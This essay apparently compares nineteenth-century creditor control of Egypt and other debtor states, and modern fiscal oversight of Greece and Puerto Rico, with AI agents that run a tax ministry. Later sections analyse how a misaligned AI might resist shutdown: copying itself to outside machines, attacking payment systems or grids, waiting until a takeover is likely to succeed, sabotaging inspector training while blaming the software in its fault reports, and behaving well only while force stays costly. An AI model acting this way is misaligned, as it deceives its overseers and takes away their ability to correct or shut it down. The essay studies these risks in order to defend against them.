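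His worry about skill is harder to dismiss, because the Egyptian precedent depended on staff as well as law. Dufferin's scheme left the public posts to Egyptians, who had to do much of the work. A ministry that adopts AI agents, by contrast, keeps its minister but may dismiss its budget officials. Keeping the formal offices can also make the problem take longer to discover. Voters who dislike a budget will blame the minister who signed it, as people in Cairo blamed Nubar, and may replace him with another minister who relies on the same agents.

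## When resistance led to occupation

In April 1879 Khedive Ismail, Egypt's ruler, dismissed the Europeans in his cabinet, and within three months he had lost his throne. Army officers and an assembly of notables then challenged foreign control again, and Britain invaded in 1882. After that, a change of prime minister in Cairo left every British adviser in place.

### Egypt from default to invasion

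Ismail had borrowed heavily for railways, telegraph lines, irrigation and sugar refineries. In November 1875 he sold Egypt's shares in the Suez Canal to the British government for about £4 million, which kept him solvent for only a few months. He suspended payments in April 1876, and on 2 May he created the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a creditor commission to receive the revenues assigned to the debt. *Bankruptcy and Financial Control in Egypt* (2024) traces the model to Tunisia, which had accepted a similar body under pressure from creditor states. France, Italy and Austria-Hungary supplied the first commissioners, and a British one joined them in 1877.

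In November 1876 two envoys of the bondholders, George Goschen from London and Edmond Joubert from Paris, persuaded Ismail to accept closer supervision. Under this arrangement, which historians call the Dual Control, a British controller oversaw revenue and a French one oversaw spending.

The controllers could see where the money went, but Ismail still governed and owned a large part of Egypt's farmland. In 1878 an international commission of inquiry recommended that he give up his estates and rule through a responsible cabinet, and he agreed in August. Nubar Pasha became prime minister, with Charles Rivers Wilson, a British official, as finance minister and a Frenchman, Ernest-Gabriel de Blignières, as minister of public works. Europeans now ran departments whose accounts they had only checked before.

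The new cabinet kept paying the creditors while its officials and soldiers waited for their salaries, and it put about 2,500 army officers on half pay. In February 1879 a crowd of these officers attacked Nubar and Wilson in the street. Ismail, who may have encouraged them, used the riot to get rid of Nubar. In April he dismissed the European ministers too, appointed an all-Egyptian cabinet under Sharif Pasha, and proposed his own plan for the debt.

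Britain and France told Ismail to abdicate. When he refused, they turned to the Ottoman sultan, who was still the khedive's legal superior, and on 26 June the sultan deposed him by telegram in favour of his son Tewfik. The European ministers did not return, but the two controllers did, on better terms. They could now attend cabinet meetings, and the khedive could not dismiss them unless their governments agreed.

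In July 1880 the Law of Liquidation settled Egypt's debt. It cut the interest on the main loan to 4 per cent, set aside roughly half of Egypt's revenue for the creditors, and capped what the government could spend on everything else. Egypt's total debt fell by only about 2 per cent, whereas the Ottoman settlement of the following year cut the Ottoman debt by more than half. Egypt kept up the payments, but the cap limited what it could spend on its army and officials.

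Resistance now came from below, led by Ahmad Urabi, a colonel from a village family in the Nile Delta. He spoke for Egyptian-born officers who resented the cuts and the Turkish-speaking elite who held the senior ranks. On 9 September 1881 he took troops to the khedive's palace and demanded a new ministry, an assembly and a larger army. Tewfik gave way. The assembly met in December and asked to vote only on the half of the budget that did not go to the creditors. The controllers still objected, because an assembly that voted on the army and salaries could easily raise spending beyond what the settlement allowed.

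On 8 January 1882 Britain and France sent the Joint Note, which promised to support Tewfik against threats to his authority. Instead, the note made him look like a client of the foreigners and pushed the assembly towards the officers. By February Urabi was war minister. In May British and French warships anchored off Alexandria, and the two consuls demanded that Urabi leave the country. The ministry resigned, but the army insisted on Urabi's return. On 11 June a riot in Alexandria killed about fifty Europeans and a larger number of Egyptians.

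The European powers met in Constantinople to discuss Egypt, but the sultan sent no troops to restore order. The British admiral at Alexandria told the Egyptians to stop strengthening the harbour forts, and on 11 July he bombarded the forts. The French ships had already left, and at the end of the month France's parliament refused to fund an expedition. The British army landed at Ismailia, on the canal, and defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September. Urabi went into exile in Ceylon.

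The foreign powers had been able to defeat Ismail without troops because he was one man and the sultan could legally depose him. By 1882 the opposition had the support of an assembly and an army, which the sultan could not dismiss by telegram. By removing a ruler who resisted them, the powers had left later resistance to people who could be removed only by force.

### Bondholders or the canal

Historians disagree about why Britain went to war. Some emphasize Egypt's debt. Faulkner argues in *All Sir Garnet* that the khedive had become a vassal of British and French finance, and that peasants were in effect paying investors in London and Paris until the country revolted. Niall Ferguson adds a personal motive, pointing out that Prime Minister William Gladstone had invested heavily in Egyptian bonds.

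The rival account starts from the Suez Canal, Britain's shortest route to India. Its best-known version is Robinson and Gallagher's *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), written with Alice Denny, which argues that disorder in Egypt drew in a reluctant British government. In extracts on The Victorian Web, they remark that the previous Conservative leaders, Disraeli and Salisbury, had not the least ambition to turn Egypt into another India. In their earlier article, however, they called the motives "confused and varied" and listed the canal, the bondholders and the fear that France would get there first. They wrote that nearly everyone in Gladstone's cabinet accepted the need to intervene, but for different reasons.

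Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, argues that the causes of the occupation lay in Britain, rejecting the view that Britain acted reluctantly. British interests in Egypt were large and growing, and governments of both parties had upheld them since the bankruptcy of 1876, so neither Egyptian disorder nor French initiatives can adequately explain the invasion. He does not attribute the war to bond prices alone. Yıldızeli, in *An Analysis of the British Invasion of Egypt (1882)*, reaches a similar position through party politics, arguing that the canal, the bondholders and British prestige together united Liberals and Conservatives behind the invasion.

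Debt alone probably does not explain why Britain attacked Egypt. Egypt was no longer in default when the British fleet opened fire, although bondholders had good reason to fear what a nationalist assembly would do next. France's decision to stay out is harder to reconcile with a debt explanation, because French investors also held a great deal of Egyptian debt. Britain had a reason to fight that France lacked, since about four-fifths of the ships that used the Suez Canal were British.

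But the canal had been open since 1869, and Britain had been content to use it without a garrison. The debt explains why British officials were inside the Egyptian government, and so why a dispute over Egypt's budget became a dispute with Britain. Most likely, financial control caused the conflict, and strategic interests made Britain willing to spend money and lives on winning it.

Whether the debt alone caused the invasion matters for the comparison with AI. If it did, creditor control would tend to turn into occupation on its own, and we might expect the same of any outside party that runs a government's revenue. If a separate interest was also necessary, we would need to ask what an AI system or its provider wants from a country beyond the work it has been given.

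### How often default ended in force

Egypt is the most famous case, which makes it a poor guide to what usually happened. In *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment*, Mitchener and Weidenmier (2005) collected 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913. They define a "supersanction" as either military pressure or foreign control of the debtor's finances. Twelve of the 43 defaults (28 per cent) met with one. These included some of the largest defaults and covered 40 per cent of all the debt in default.

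Eight of the twelve supersanctions imposed financial control, and only four involved gunboats. Venezuela was blockaded, while Costa Rica, Guatemala and Nicaragua gave in to threats. (American marines did land in Nicaragua in 1912, during a civil war.) Each of the twelve fell on a different country, so nearly half of the countries that defaulted eventually faced a supersanction, although most defaults did not lead to one. Bondholders sometimes took assets instead. Peru, for example, handed over its railways for 66 years.

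The supersanctions worked, at least for investors. The gap between the yields on a country's bonds and on British government bonds fell by about eight percentage points on average. Egypt's fell from 5.6 points to 1.6 and Venezuela's from 16.3 to 2.8. These countries had spent nearly half the time before supersanctions in default, and almost none of the time afterwards. Seizing assets was much less effective. Three of the six countries that gave up railways or land defaulted again within ten years.

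Force could also reduce trade. Mitchener and Weidenmier estimate that Venezuela's trade fell by about 30 per cent during the blockade by Britain, Germany and Italy in 1902–3, and that Egypt's trade under British control was more than 40 per cent below what their model would otherwise predict. But force sometimes directly benefited the countries that used it. In 1904 an international tribunal at The Hague ruled that Venezuela had to pay the three blockading powers before its other creditors.

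These figures need some care because the paper's account of Egypt contains mistakes (it says Egyptian nationalists deposed Ismail), and its dates for British control begin in 1881, before the British invaded. A more serious problem is that powers did not choose at random whom to coerce. An earlier draft of the paper, *How Are Sovereign Debtors Punished?* (2004), observed that supersanctions seemed to be reserved for defaulters of strategic or military importance. A country that a great power is already determined to hold may look like a safer borrower for that reason alone. Gersovitz's *A Review of Michael Tomz's Reputation and International Cooperation* (2009) reports that Tomz, a political scientist, goes further, arguing that states repaid to protect their reputation with future lenders and that military and trade sanctions were unimportant in sustaining lending.

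Four of the eight cases of financial control turned into foreign rule. Tunisia, Egypt and Morocco had lost their independence by 1913, and the Dominican Republic came under American military rule in 1916. In the Ottoman Empire, Greece, Serbia and Liberia, foreigners controlled some of the revenue, but no creditor power took over the government.

Five of these countries give a reasonable spread.

| State | Resistance to financial control | What made force cheap or expensive | Outcome |
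|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Ismail's dismissals in 1879; the Urabi movement | British naval strength; France stood aside | British occupation, 1882 |
| Tunisia | Little before the invasion | A French army next door in Algeria; Britain and Germany had signalled that they would not object | French protectorate, 1881 |
| Dominican Republic | In 1916 the president refused American control of the treasury and army | Close to the United States, with no rival power nearby | American military government, 1916–24 |
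| Ottoman Empire | Smuggling and protests, but no formal attempt to leave for some forty years | A large army, and several powers unwilling to see one of them gain | No occupation over the debt |
| Greece | Politicians resisted, and the commission had a small role | Britain, France and Russia had guaranteed its independence | No occupation over the debt |

Resistance only partly explains the outcomes in the table. Greek politicians resisted, but their country was not taken over. The Tunisian government hardly resisted its commission, and France invaded anyway, citing raids by border tribes. The column on the cost of force explains the outcomes better. In each of the three occupied countries, one power could act without much risk of fighting another. Resistance seems mainly to have determined when occupation happened. In Egypt and the Dominican Republic, it prompted an occupation that had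 been possible for years.

The Dominican case also moved in stages. In the 1890s an American company, the San Domingo Improvement Company, collected customs on behalf of bondholders, but the country still defaulted. President Theodore Roosevelt concluded that private creditors could not enforce reforms, and in 1905 American officials took over the customs houses. In 1916 the United States took over the government. Such arrangements often disappointed even when a state backed them. Gulati writes in *Mitu Gulati Review of Noel Maurer*, a discussion of American intervention abroad, that attempts to take over a debtor's tax system typically failed and that the credits went unpaid.

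### A choice between influence and occupation

A hypothetical example shows how resistance and the cost of force interact. Suppose informal control of a country is worth 60 a year to the controlling power. Occupation would be worth 90, because the power could take everything it wanted, but soldiers and administrators would cost 50, leaving 40.

| Situation | Informal control | Occupation | Better for the controlling power |
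|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance, force costs 50 | 60 | 90 − 50 = 40 | Informal control |
| Resistance, force costs 50 | 20 | 90 − 50 = 40 | Occupation |
| No resistance, force costs 10 | 60 | 90 − 10 = 80 | Occupation |

In the first row, the foreign power leaves the local government alone. In the second, resistance has cut the value of informal control to 20, so occupation becomes worthwhile, which is roughly what happened in Egypt. In the third, the power occupies without any resistance because force has become easy to use, as it was for France in Tunisia.

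A power does better to occupy a country when the yield from occupation, minus the cost of force, exceeds the yield from informal control. For example, occupation might yield 90, while informal control yields 60 from an obedient country and 20 from a resisting one. If force costs less than 30, the power gains by occupying even an obedient country. If force costs more than 70, the power loses by occupying even a resisting one. Between 30 and 70, whether the power gains by occupying depends on how much the country resists.

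The same calculation shows how much a country can safely resist. When force costs 50, the local government can reduce the value of informal control from 60 to just above 40 before occupation becomes attractive, so it has a margin of 20. If the cost of force falls to 35, the margin shrinks to 5. Resistance that was previously safe could then lead to occupation.

Real decisions are messier, mostly in ways that favour escalation. For example, the power can misjudge the cost. Gallagher and Robinson describe how Gladstone's government meant to restore a stable Egyptian government and withdraw. But the expedition damaged that government so badly that only direct British force could keep it working, and a short campaign became a prolonged occupation. In illustrative numbers, Gladstone may have expected to pay 20 once and instead owed 50 a year.

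Another is that the people who gain from occupation may not be the ones who pay for it. If investors collect the 90 and taxpayers bear the 50, investors will prefer occupation to informal control even when the country offers no resistance. Bondholders were usually held back because they had no army and had to persuade a government, which often refused.

The calculation also leaves out a peaceful alternative, which is to reduce the debt so that informal control is less hated, as in the Ottoman settlement. A larger cut in 1880 might not have prevented the invasion of Egypt, because Urabi's officers had other grievances and Britain would still have had an interest in the canal.

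### What an AI would need in reserve

The creditors' officials mostly kept accounts, but European fleets could intervene if a debtor expelled them. The agents in the tax agency example have the ministry's files, passwords and trust, but none of these would stop a technician from switching them off.

To escalate as Britain did, an AI would first have to keep running after being ordered to stop, probably as copies on computers that neither the ministry nor the provider controlled. It would then have to make the government worse off for resisting. It could break into payment systems or power grids, or attack with armed drones that a defence ministry had placed under its direction. Refusing to work is a weaker threat than sending a fleet, which can come back, because a ministry that has managed for a year without its agents no longer fears losing them.

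In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face but stopped when staff shut the tests down. This suggests that breaking into a system is easier than keeping control of it when its owners resist.

An attempt to shut an AI down would test whether it had hidden means of resisting. For more than two years the Dual Control and the European ministers looked like an administrative arrangement, and Ismail could have read every account book without learning what would happen if he dismissed them. A government that has never tried to remove its AI agents likewise doesn't know what would happen if it did.

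The decision to shut down a misaligned AI also changes the AI's own calculation. Suppose quietly steering assessments is worth 60 to it, while openly seizing control is worth 90 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worth 90p, and a patient AI would wait until p passed two-thirds. Once the ministry has decided to switch it off, the AI can no longer get the 60, so any chance of success makes an attempt better than none. Even a one-in-ten chance is worth 9. Britain was under less pressure in 1882 because it could have accepted a weaker position in Egypt and tried diplomacy again later.

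The ministry could rehearse a shutdown by stopping the agents in one district for a week. Every government that relies on such a system should do this, because it would show fairly well how much disruption a full shutdown would cause. It would reveal much less about whether the AI would resist a full shutdown by force, since an AI that valued its position and had some means of defending it would gain nothing by fighting over a single district.

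Egypt suggests that preparing to resist can also bring on an attack. The British admiral opened fire because the Egyptians were strengthening their forts. Similarly, if an AI already had the means to fight a shutdown, a government that began training inspectors and installing separate off switches might provoke it to fight. The same preparations are safe if the AI does not yet have those means, so governments should make them before anyone has reason to fear it.

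The third row of the table affects how to interpret an AI's good behaviour. A misaligned AI for which force costs 50 will stay within its role and may be pleasant to work with. If a later version can copy itself more easily and break into more networks, that cost might fall to 10, and the AI would then prefer open control even though nobody had resisted it and its goals had not changed. An observer who saw only the first period could not distinguish this AI from one that did not want control and would refuse it however low the cost.

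Some tests could help to separate them. Engineers could give the agents what looks like an easy, undetected chance to take control, so that the cost of force appears to be 10, and watch what they do. As with staged emergencies, the result would mean little if the model recognised the test. It is safer to keep the actual cost high by keeping weapons, power grids and spare computing capacity out of reach of the systems that do the paperwork. In the example, a cost above 70 makes escalation a bad choice whether or not people resist, and nobody needs to know the AI's goals. States did something similar in 1907, when a peace conference at The Hague agreed that they would not use force to recover contract debts unless the debtor had refused arbitration. The agreement left creditor states as strong as before but made attacking a debtor harder to justify.

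An obvious objection is that this argument assumes the AI would have force to use. The creditor powers had navies before they lent money to Egypt, but an AI does not acquire an army by drafting budgets and approving refunds. Without one it cannot escalate, so its control would last only as long as the government found it convenient, and the first serious resistance would end it. This seems right for today's systems in a tax agency. It also means that the Egyptian sequence does not support the idea that quiet control by AI turns into open control without some other source of force.

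Like an AI provider, the bondholders had no navy. They relied on governments that had refused to help them in 1875 but sent warships in 1882, once the debt had become tied to other things those governments wanted. Egypt's ruler, Tewfik, also helped by taking British protection during the campaign and declaring Urabi a rebel, which allowed Britain to claim that it was defending the lawful government. An AI provider could get help from the same two sources. Its home state might threaten a country that tried to expel it, especially if that state used the same systems for intelligence or defence. A president whose re-election depended on the provider's agents might send the police to keep the technicians out.

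A misaligned AI would find this much harder. A government that fought to protect it would think it was protecting a useful service, and could change sides as soon as it learned what the agents were doing. Tewfik knew whom he was inviting in, but the president with police at the door would have to remain mistaken about the AI for as long as it needed him.

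## Modern fiscal oversight and the threat to cut off funds

Britain used an army to overrule Egypt's government in 1882. In July 2015, the Greek government accepted its foreign lenders' terms eight days after voters had rejected similar ones, though no lender had threatened force. An outside board has been in charge of the budget of Puerto Rico, a US territory, since 2016, also without the use of troops. Greece and Puerto Rico both kept their elections, legislatures and ministries throughout.

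### Greece and the summer of 2015

In the spring of 2010, after Greece admitted that its deficit was far larger than it had reported, investors would no longer lend to it at rates it could afford. The other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to states in financial trouble, agreed to lend it €110 billion. Two more loan programmes followed, in 2012 and 2015. By the time the last one ended in August 2018, Greece had received nearly €290 billion.

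The lenders paid in instalments. Each programme came with a memorandum that listed measures and deadlines, and officials from the European Commission, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the IMF regularly reviewed Greece's progress. The finance ministers of the euro countries and the IMF's board then decided whether to release the next payment. The conditions reached far into domestic policy. In 2012 Greece cut its minimum wage by 22 per cent, and in 2017 it moved its tax agency out of the finance ministry's control.

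The Greek parliament voted for the programmes and Greek officials carried them out, so the lenders' main sanction was to withhold loan payments. In 2011 Prime Minister George Papandreou announced a referendum on a new loan deal. Germany and France replied that Greece would not get its next €8 billion until it had voted. He dropped the referendum within days and left office that November.

In January 2015 Greeks elected Alexis Tsipras, who had promised to end the terms set by Greece's lenders. Savers were already moving their money out of Greek banks, and from February the banks relied on emergency loans from Greece's central bank. The ECB, which could cap these loans, raised the cap from about €60 billion in February to about €89 billion in late June, while Tsipras and the lenders failed to agree.

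1. On 27 June Tsipras called a referendum on the lenders' latest terms. The other finance ministers refused to extend the programme, which was due to end three days later.
2. On 28 June the ECB left the cap where it was. The banks could not meet further withdrawals, so the government closed them and brought in capital controls, which limit how much money people can take out of banks or send abroad. Greeks could withdraw €60 a day.
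3. On 30 June the programme ended, and Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF.
4. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the terms.
5. On 6 July the ECB kept the cap and tightened the rules on what the banks had to pledge for the loans they already had.
6. On 13 July, after a night of talks, Tsipras accepted the conditions for a new programme of up to €86 billion. They included changes to pensions and sales tax, a fund to manage or sell €50 billion of state assets, and a duty to agree relevant draft laws with the lenders before parliament saw them.
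7. On 16 July parliament passed the first measures, and the ECB raised the cap by €900 million the same day. The banks reopened on 20 July.

With savers queuing at cash machines, the ECB only had to freeze emergency lending, not take any money back. Its defenders point out that emergency loans are only for solvent banks, and that Greek banks held assets whose value depended on a state about to lose its own funding. Critics answer that the ECB's decisions helped to determine whether the banks were solvent. Both points are fair, and together they explain why the ECB did not need to state a threat. It had made an explicit one in Cyprus two years earlier. After the Cypriot parliament rejected a rescue plan, the ECB announced that it would keep emergency lending in place only until 25 March 2013 unless Cyprus agreed a programme. Cyprus agreed one on the day of the deadline.

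Tsipras could have refused and issued a new currency. But Greece had no notes ready, the new money would probably have lost much of its value immediately, and polls showed that most Greeks wanted to keep the euro. His five months of resistance did win a lower target for the budget surplus before interest. The old programme had required 4.5 per cent of national income in 2016, and the new one required 0.5 per cent.

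### Puerto Rico's oversight board

By 2016 Puerto Rico owed more than $70 billion. American cities can cut their debts in a bankruptcy court, but federal law barred the island and its public companies from doing so. On 30 June that year, the day before Puerto Rico owed payments it could not make, the Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act (PROMESA) became law. It halted creditors' lawsuits and set up a court procedure for reducing the debt. In return, the island had to accept a Financial Oversight and Management Board.

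The US president appoints the board's seven voting members, six of them from lists that congressional leaders supply. The governor of Puerto Rico, or someone the governor names, sits on the board without a vote. The governor proposes a multi-year fiscal plan and a yearly budget, but the board alone decides whether to accept them. If it rejects them, it can write its own, and the law treats that version as if the governor and legislature had approved it. The board also reviews large contracts and can go to court against laws that conflict with its plan. In 2023, at the board's request, a federal judge annulled a Puerto Rican labour law.

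Under PROMESA, the board must dissolve once it certifies that Puerto Rico can borrow at reasonable rates and has balanced its budget for four years in a row under set accounting rules. Ten years after the first appointments, the columnist Rodríguez (2026) noted in *La “Junta Fiscal Temporera” de Puerto Rico* that the board's mandate still had no clear end.

The board still uses its powers. In October 2026 Governor Jenniffer González wanted to suspend the sales tax on prepared food for two months to offset higher electricity bills. She had to ask the board, whose director questioned the idea in a letter, according to The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Governor Seeks Power Bill Relief* (2026). In November, after two lawsuits by her administration, Puerto Rico's Supreme Court voided the contract of LUMA Energy, the private company that runs the power lines. El Nuevo Día's *Enorme incertidumbre* (2026)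 reports that the board responded that it had authority to review contracts and that any next step must fit the fiscal plan it had certified for the power utility. Elected officials and local courts can still make large decisions, but the board can influence what happens afterward.

The board's own position is less settled, because President Donald Trump dismissed most of its members in 2025 and three of them sued. A federal judge permanently blocked their removal on 1 September 2026 because the president had given no cause, according to *Federal Judge Permanently Blocks Trump’s Unlawful Federal Oversight and Management Board Firings* (2026), a statement from Democracy Defenders Fund, which represented them. Trump had not replaced the dismissed members who did not sue, leaving four of the seven seats filled, according to Delgado's *Donald Trump leaves three financial Oversight Board seats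 vacant* (2026). He could still try to remove the three who sued for cause.

### Old commissions and modern overseers

| | Ottoman and Greek commissions | Greece, 2010–18 | Puerto Rico since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A decree negotiated with bondholders (Ottoman Empire); a settlement after a lost war (Greece, 1898) | Loan agreements that the Greek parliament approved | A law of the US Congress |
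| Who chose the overseers | Mostly bondholders' groups and banks (Ottoman); six European powers (Greece) | The Commission, the ECB and the IMF | The US president, mostly from congressional lists |
| How it ends | When the state has paid off the debt | At a fixed date, with lighter checks until Greece has repaid most of the European loans | When the board certifies credit access and four balanced budgets |
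| To whom the overseers answer | Bondholders or creditor governments | Lender governments, their parliaments and the IMF's members | The president and Congress, within limits that US courts enforce |

The main change is in who lends and who appoints the overseers. Private bondholders chose most of the Ottoman council, whereas Greece's lenders after 2010 were mainly public bodies that answered, at some distance, to elected governments. Greece also had a seat among the euro's finance ministers and on the ECB's council, while the Ottoman Empire never had a comparable seat among the powers. Greek voters still had no way to remove the officials who reviewed their budget.

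Puerto Rico is a poor example of informal empire, because it is not a sovereign state and Washington's power over it is formal. Its residents cannot vote for president and have no voting member of Congress. The board is better evidence of how an elected government can keep working under an unelected one. The law the judge enforced in 2026 protects board members from removal by the president, and the island's voters had no say in the dispute.

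### Results and costs

Defenders of both arrangements first point to consent. Greek parliaments voted for the loans, and Congress passed PROMESA by its ordinary procedure. Voters in the lending countries, some of which were poorer than Greece, also had reason to ask for conditions. The defenders' stronger argument is that Greece needed the money. In 2009 its government's spending, excluding interest, exceeded its revenue by about 10 per cent of national income. Without loans it would have had to close that gap at once, so at least some of the hardship would have come anyway.

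By 2018 the gap had become a surplus of about 4 per cent, and Greece could borrow from investors again. *Puerto Rico Debt and Oversight Board Explained* (Morales, 2026) reports that, by the board's account, Puerto Rico's debt has fallen from over $70 billion to $37 billion. The board also claims 12 restructurings that cut debt payments by more than $55 billion over 40 years, but The Rio Times' *Puerto Rico Board Cites US$32M Fuel Cost* (2026) found no independent audit of the board's figures. The power utility has been in bankruptcy proceedings since 2017. Its remaining bondholders claim about $12 billion, and the board has offered them $3 billion.

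The costs were heavy, above all in Greece, where the economy shrank by about a quarter and more than 27 per cent of workers were unemployed in 2013. Greek public debt was larger relative to national income in 2018 than in 2009. IMF staff conceded in a 2013 review that they had underestimated the damage from budget cuts. In Puerto Rico, which has 35 per cent fewer nurses than it needs, the board's opposition has stalled a bill to raise nurses' pay, according to Truthdig's *Under the US Oversight Board’s Shadow*. Florida's hospitals pay nearly twice as much as the island's public ones, so some nurses would have left under any budget, but a pay rise might have kept others.

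Consent is the weakest part of the defence. The Ottoman government also agreed to its debt administration, and Tsipras signed in a week when Greece's banks were shut. Every borrower agrees under some pressure, as the lenders could point out, but that makes a signature or a vote in parliament poor evidence that the government could have refused.

### Why a cut-off can compel

Greek resistance was serious, but it had largely failed within days of the banks closing. Control can therefore rest on a service that the government cannot do without for long enough to replace it, even with no force in reserve. The agents in the tax agency example have no troops, but they or their provider could keep their influence despite serious resistance for the same reason.

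The threat works only if meeting the demand costs the government less than going without the service until a replacement works, and the government believes the other side will carry out the threat. In the earlier example, an agency that had lost its inspectors would collect about 100 less over four years if it dropped its agents. Suppose the provider threatens to leave unless parliament grants AI firms a tax exemption that costs 3 a year, or 60 over twenty years. The government does better to give in. If the agency had kept enough inspectors to cut the shortfall to 50, the government would do better to refuse.

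That calculation leaves out how soon a government needs the money. A government that would gain over twenty years by refusing must still pay this month's salaries, and Greece had only days. Modest preparations could give governments more time. A ministry might keep a cash reserve, or save a copy of last month's pension payments so that it could repeat them while it built a better system.

Whether a threat to cut off funds is believable depends on what the party making it would lose by carrying it out. In 2010, a Greek default could have brought down French and German banks that held the country's bonds. By 2015, those banks had sold or written off most of the bonds and the euro countries had a permanent rescue fund, so lenders had less to fear from a Greek exit. Giving way might also have encouraged other borrowers to ask for easier terms. An AI provider that withdrew its service from a tax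 agency would instead push other governments to look for ways to stop relying on it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 the rocket company SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a program in which developers write software with AI models from several companies. OpenAI, which supplied some of the models, gave notice on 28 August that it would stop on 12 November because it did not trust companies owned by Elon Musk to keep to its terms of use. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

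OpenAI never cut off access but extended it when the day came, and the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX had just renamed the program. The agreement adds protections on how customers may use the models and their output, and it includes OpenAI's most advanced model, Astra.

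The threat seems to have worked, since OpenAI ended up with stronger terms, but it might equally have been one that would have hurt OpenAI too much to carry out. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI did not want to lose a popular outlet before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just paid so much for. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

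Cursor was also far less dependent than Greece's banks. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports. Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor. Developers could also have paid OpenAI directly, although Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists features that would not have worked that way, including autocomplete and background agents. Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Cursor lost that assurance when its ownership changed, although it had not broken any terms itself. A ministry could lose the same assurance through an election or a quarrel between governments.

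### Whether an AI could make the threat itself

A provider can threaten a government in a private meeting, and the government may keep dealing with it, as Greece did with its lenders. But an AI system that demanded a change in the law would reveal that it was acting on its own. The ministry would call the provider, which would have strong reason to withdraw the model because its business depends on obedient products.

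The AI would also find it hard to keep up a refusal. The ECB could hold its cap for as long as its council wished, but a model that stops processing refunds runs on computers that other people control, and engineers can restart it, retrain it or load an earlier version. Restarting might fail if the refusal came from the model's training, because every copy would then behave the same way. An earlier version would help only if it lacked the fault and still worked, and a government could require the provider by contract to keep it working.

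The threat would be credible if no other version of the AI or rival system could do the work and people could not do it by hand. Even so, officials would know the system was hostile and would accept its demand only to gain time to replace it. Greece could settle with its lenders because it expected them to release the money as agreed. A ministry would have much less reason to expect an AI that had already deceived it to keep an agreement.

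A misaligned AI might do better not to state any demand. Suppose refunds fail for two days each time the agency starts to train new inspectors, and the agents blame the training software in their fault reports. Officials might cancel the training to keep the payments running, and nobody would see this as giving in to a threat. This works only if officials wrongly believe the software is at fault, which they could test by starting the training in some randomly chosen districts without telling the agents.

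## Limited claims of bondholders and open-ended goals of AI

Greece could settle with its lenders in 2015 because they wanted things it could supply. The Ottoman bondholders of 1881 wanted interest and the return of their principal, and a government that paid both in full would be rid of them. Whether a government could settle with a misaligned AI in the same way depends on what the AI wants and how much would satisfy it.

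### A claim with a ceiling

Suppose an investor holds a government bond that pays 5 a year. If the government's revenue doubles, he still receives 5. Controlling the government benefits him only as far as it makes that payment safer. Once the pledged taxes comfortably cover the interest, also running the schools or the courts would earn him nothing more.

A bondholder loses if he demands too much. Suppose a state owes its creditors 100 a year and can raise only 60. If all extra revenue goes to the creditors, the state has little reason to collect more, and it may default and pay 10. If the creditors cut their claim to 40, the state keeps whatever it raises beyond that, and they receive 40 instead of 10. Creditors could therefore gain from a reduction like the Ottoman one of 1881. Anyone who had bought a defaulted bond for a fraction of its face value might make a profit.

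A limit on what creditors can claim helps a debtor only if the debtor can pay that much. Before 1881 the Ottoman Empire owed more than it could ever pay, so its creditors gained from every additional lira, just as they would have with an unlimited claim. The reduction of the debt in 1881 made full repayment possible.

The bond limited what an investor could claim from the Ottomans, but investors' desire for money had no obvious end. An investor whom the Ottomans had repaid would have lent the money to someone else.

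### How the creditors' aims grew

The banks that arranged Ottoman loans earned a commission on each one, so they would have lost business if the government had paid off its debts and stopped borrowing. The government kept borrowing after 1881 and pledged more taxes as security. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, in June 1914 the government expected revenue of 28.2 million liras, of which about 14 million would go to the debt administration. In 1911 the taxes assigned by the original decree had brought in only about a sixth of state revenue. The figures are not directly comparable, because the administration also handled money for later loans, but the creditors' officials clearly had a much larger role than the decree had given them.

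Foreign investors also had an interest in the railways. The government promised railway companies a minimum income per kilometre. If it guaranteed 15,000 francs and a line earned 9,000, it owed the company 6,000 for each kilometre. The debt administration collected farm taxes along some of the routes to cover these payments. Birdal argues that the administration played a crucial part in building the railways and made the empire safer for foreign investors, whose direct investment rose sharply. A 1903 decree gave the government three-quarters of any surplus from the administration's taxes. The government used this income to back new borrowing and the guarantee for the Baghdad Railway, a German-led project that worried France.

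By 1914 strategic aims could override the bondholders' interest. The Ottoman government was in deficit and wanted to raise customs duties by 4 per cent. France and Russia agreed conditionally, but Britain and Germany blocked the increase by tying it to their dispute over the Baghdad Railway. Ordinary bondholders should have welcomed the higher duties, because the extra revenue would have made the government a safer debtor.

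The creditors had help in expanding their role. Şen's *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)* treats the administration as the joint work of bondholders, foreign governments and Ottoman officials, and those officials also wanted the loans and railways.

### Goals that no payment satisfies

A misaligned AI might have an unlimited goal from the start. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so more chips and electricity always help. The AI would find fewer primes if its owners shut it down or changed its goal, so it has reason to resist both. If a government gave it a data centre, it would have just as much use for a second.

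Ordinary goals can have this property too. An agent that aims to collect as much tax as possible can always do better by auditing harder or influencing the tax law, whereas one that aims to collect what each taxpayer legally owes has finished when the last assessment is correct.

Writers on AI risk often argue that most goals are open-ended. This may be true of all possible goals, but training does not choose among them at random. Companies mostly reward models for completing assigned tasks, many of which have an end. Training can still go wrong, and nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its inner workings.

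Three properties could make a misaligned AI easier to live with.

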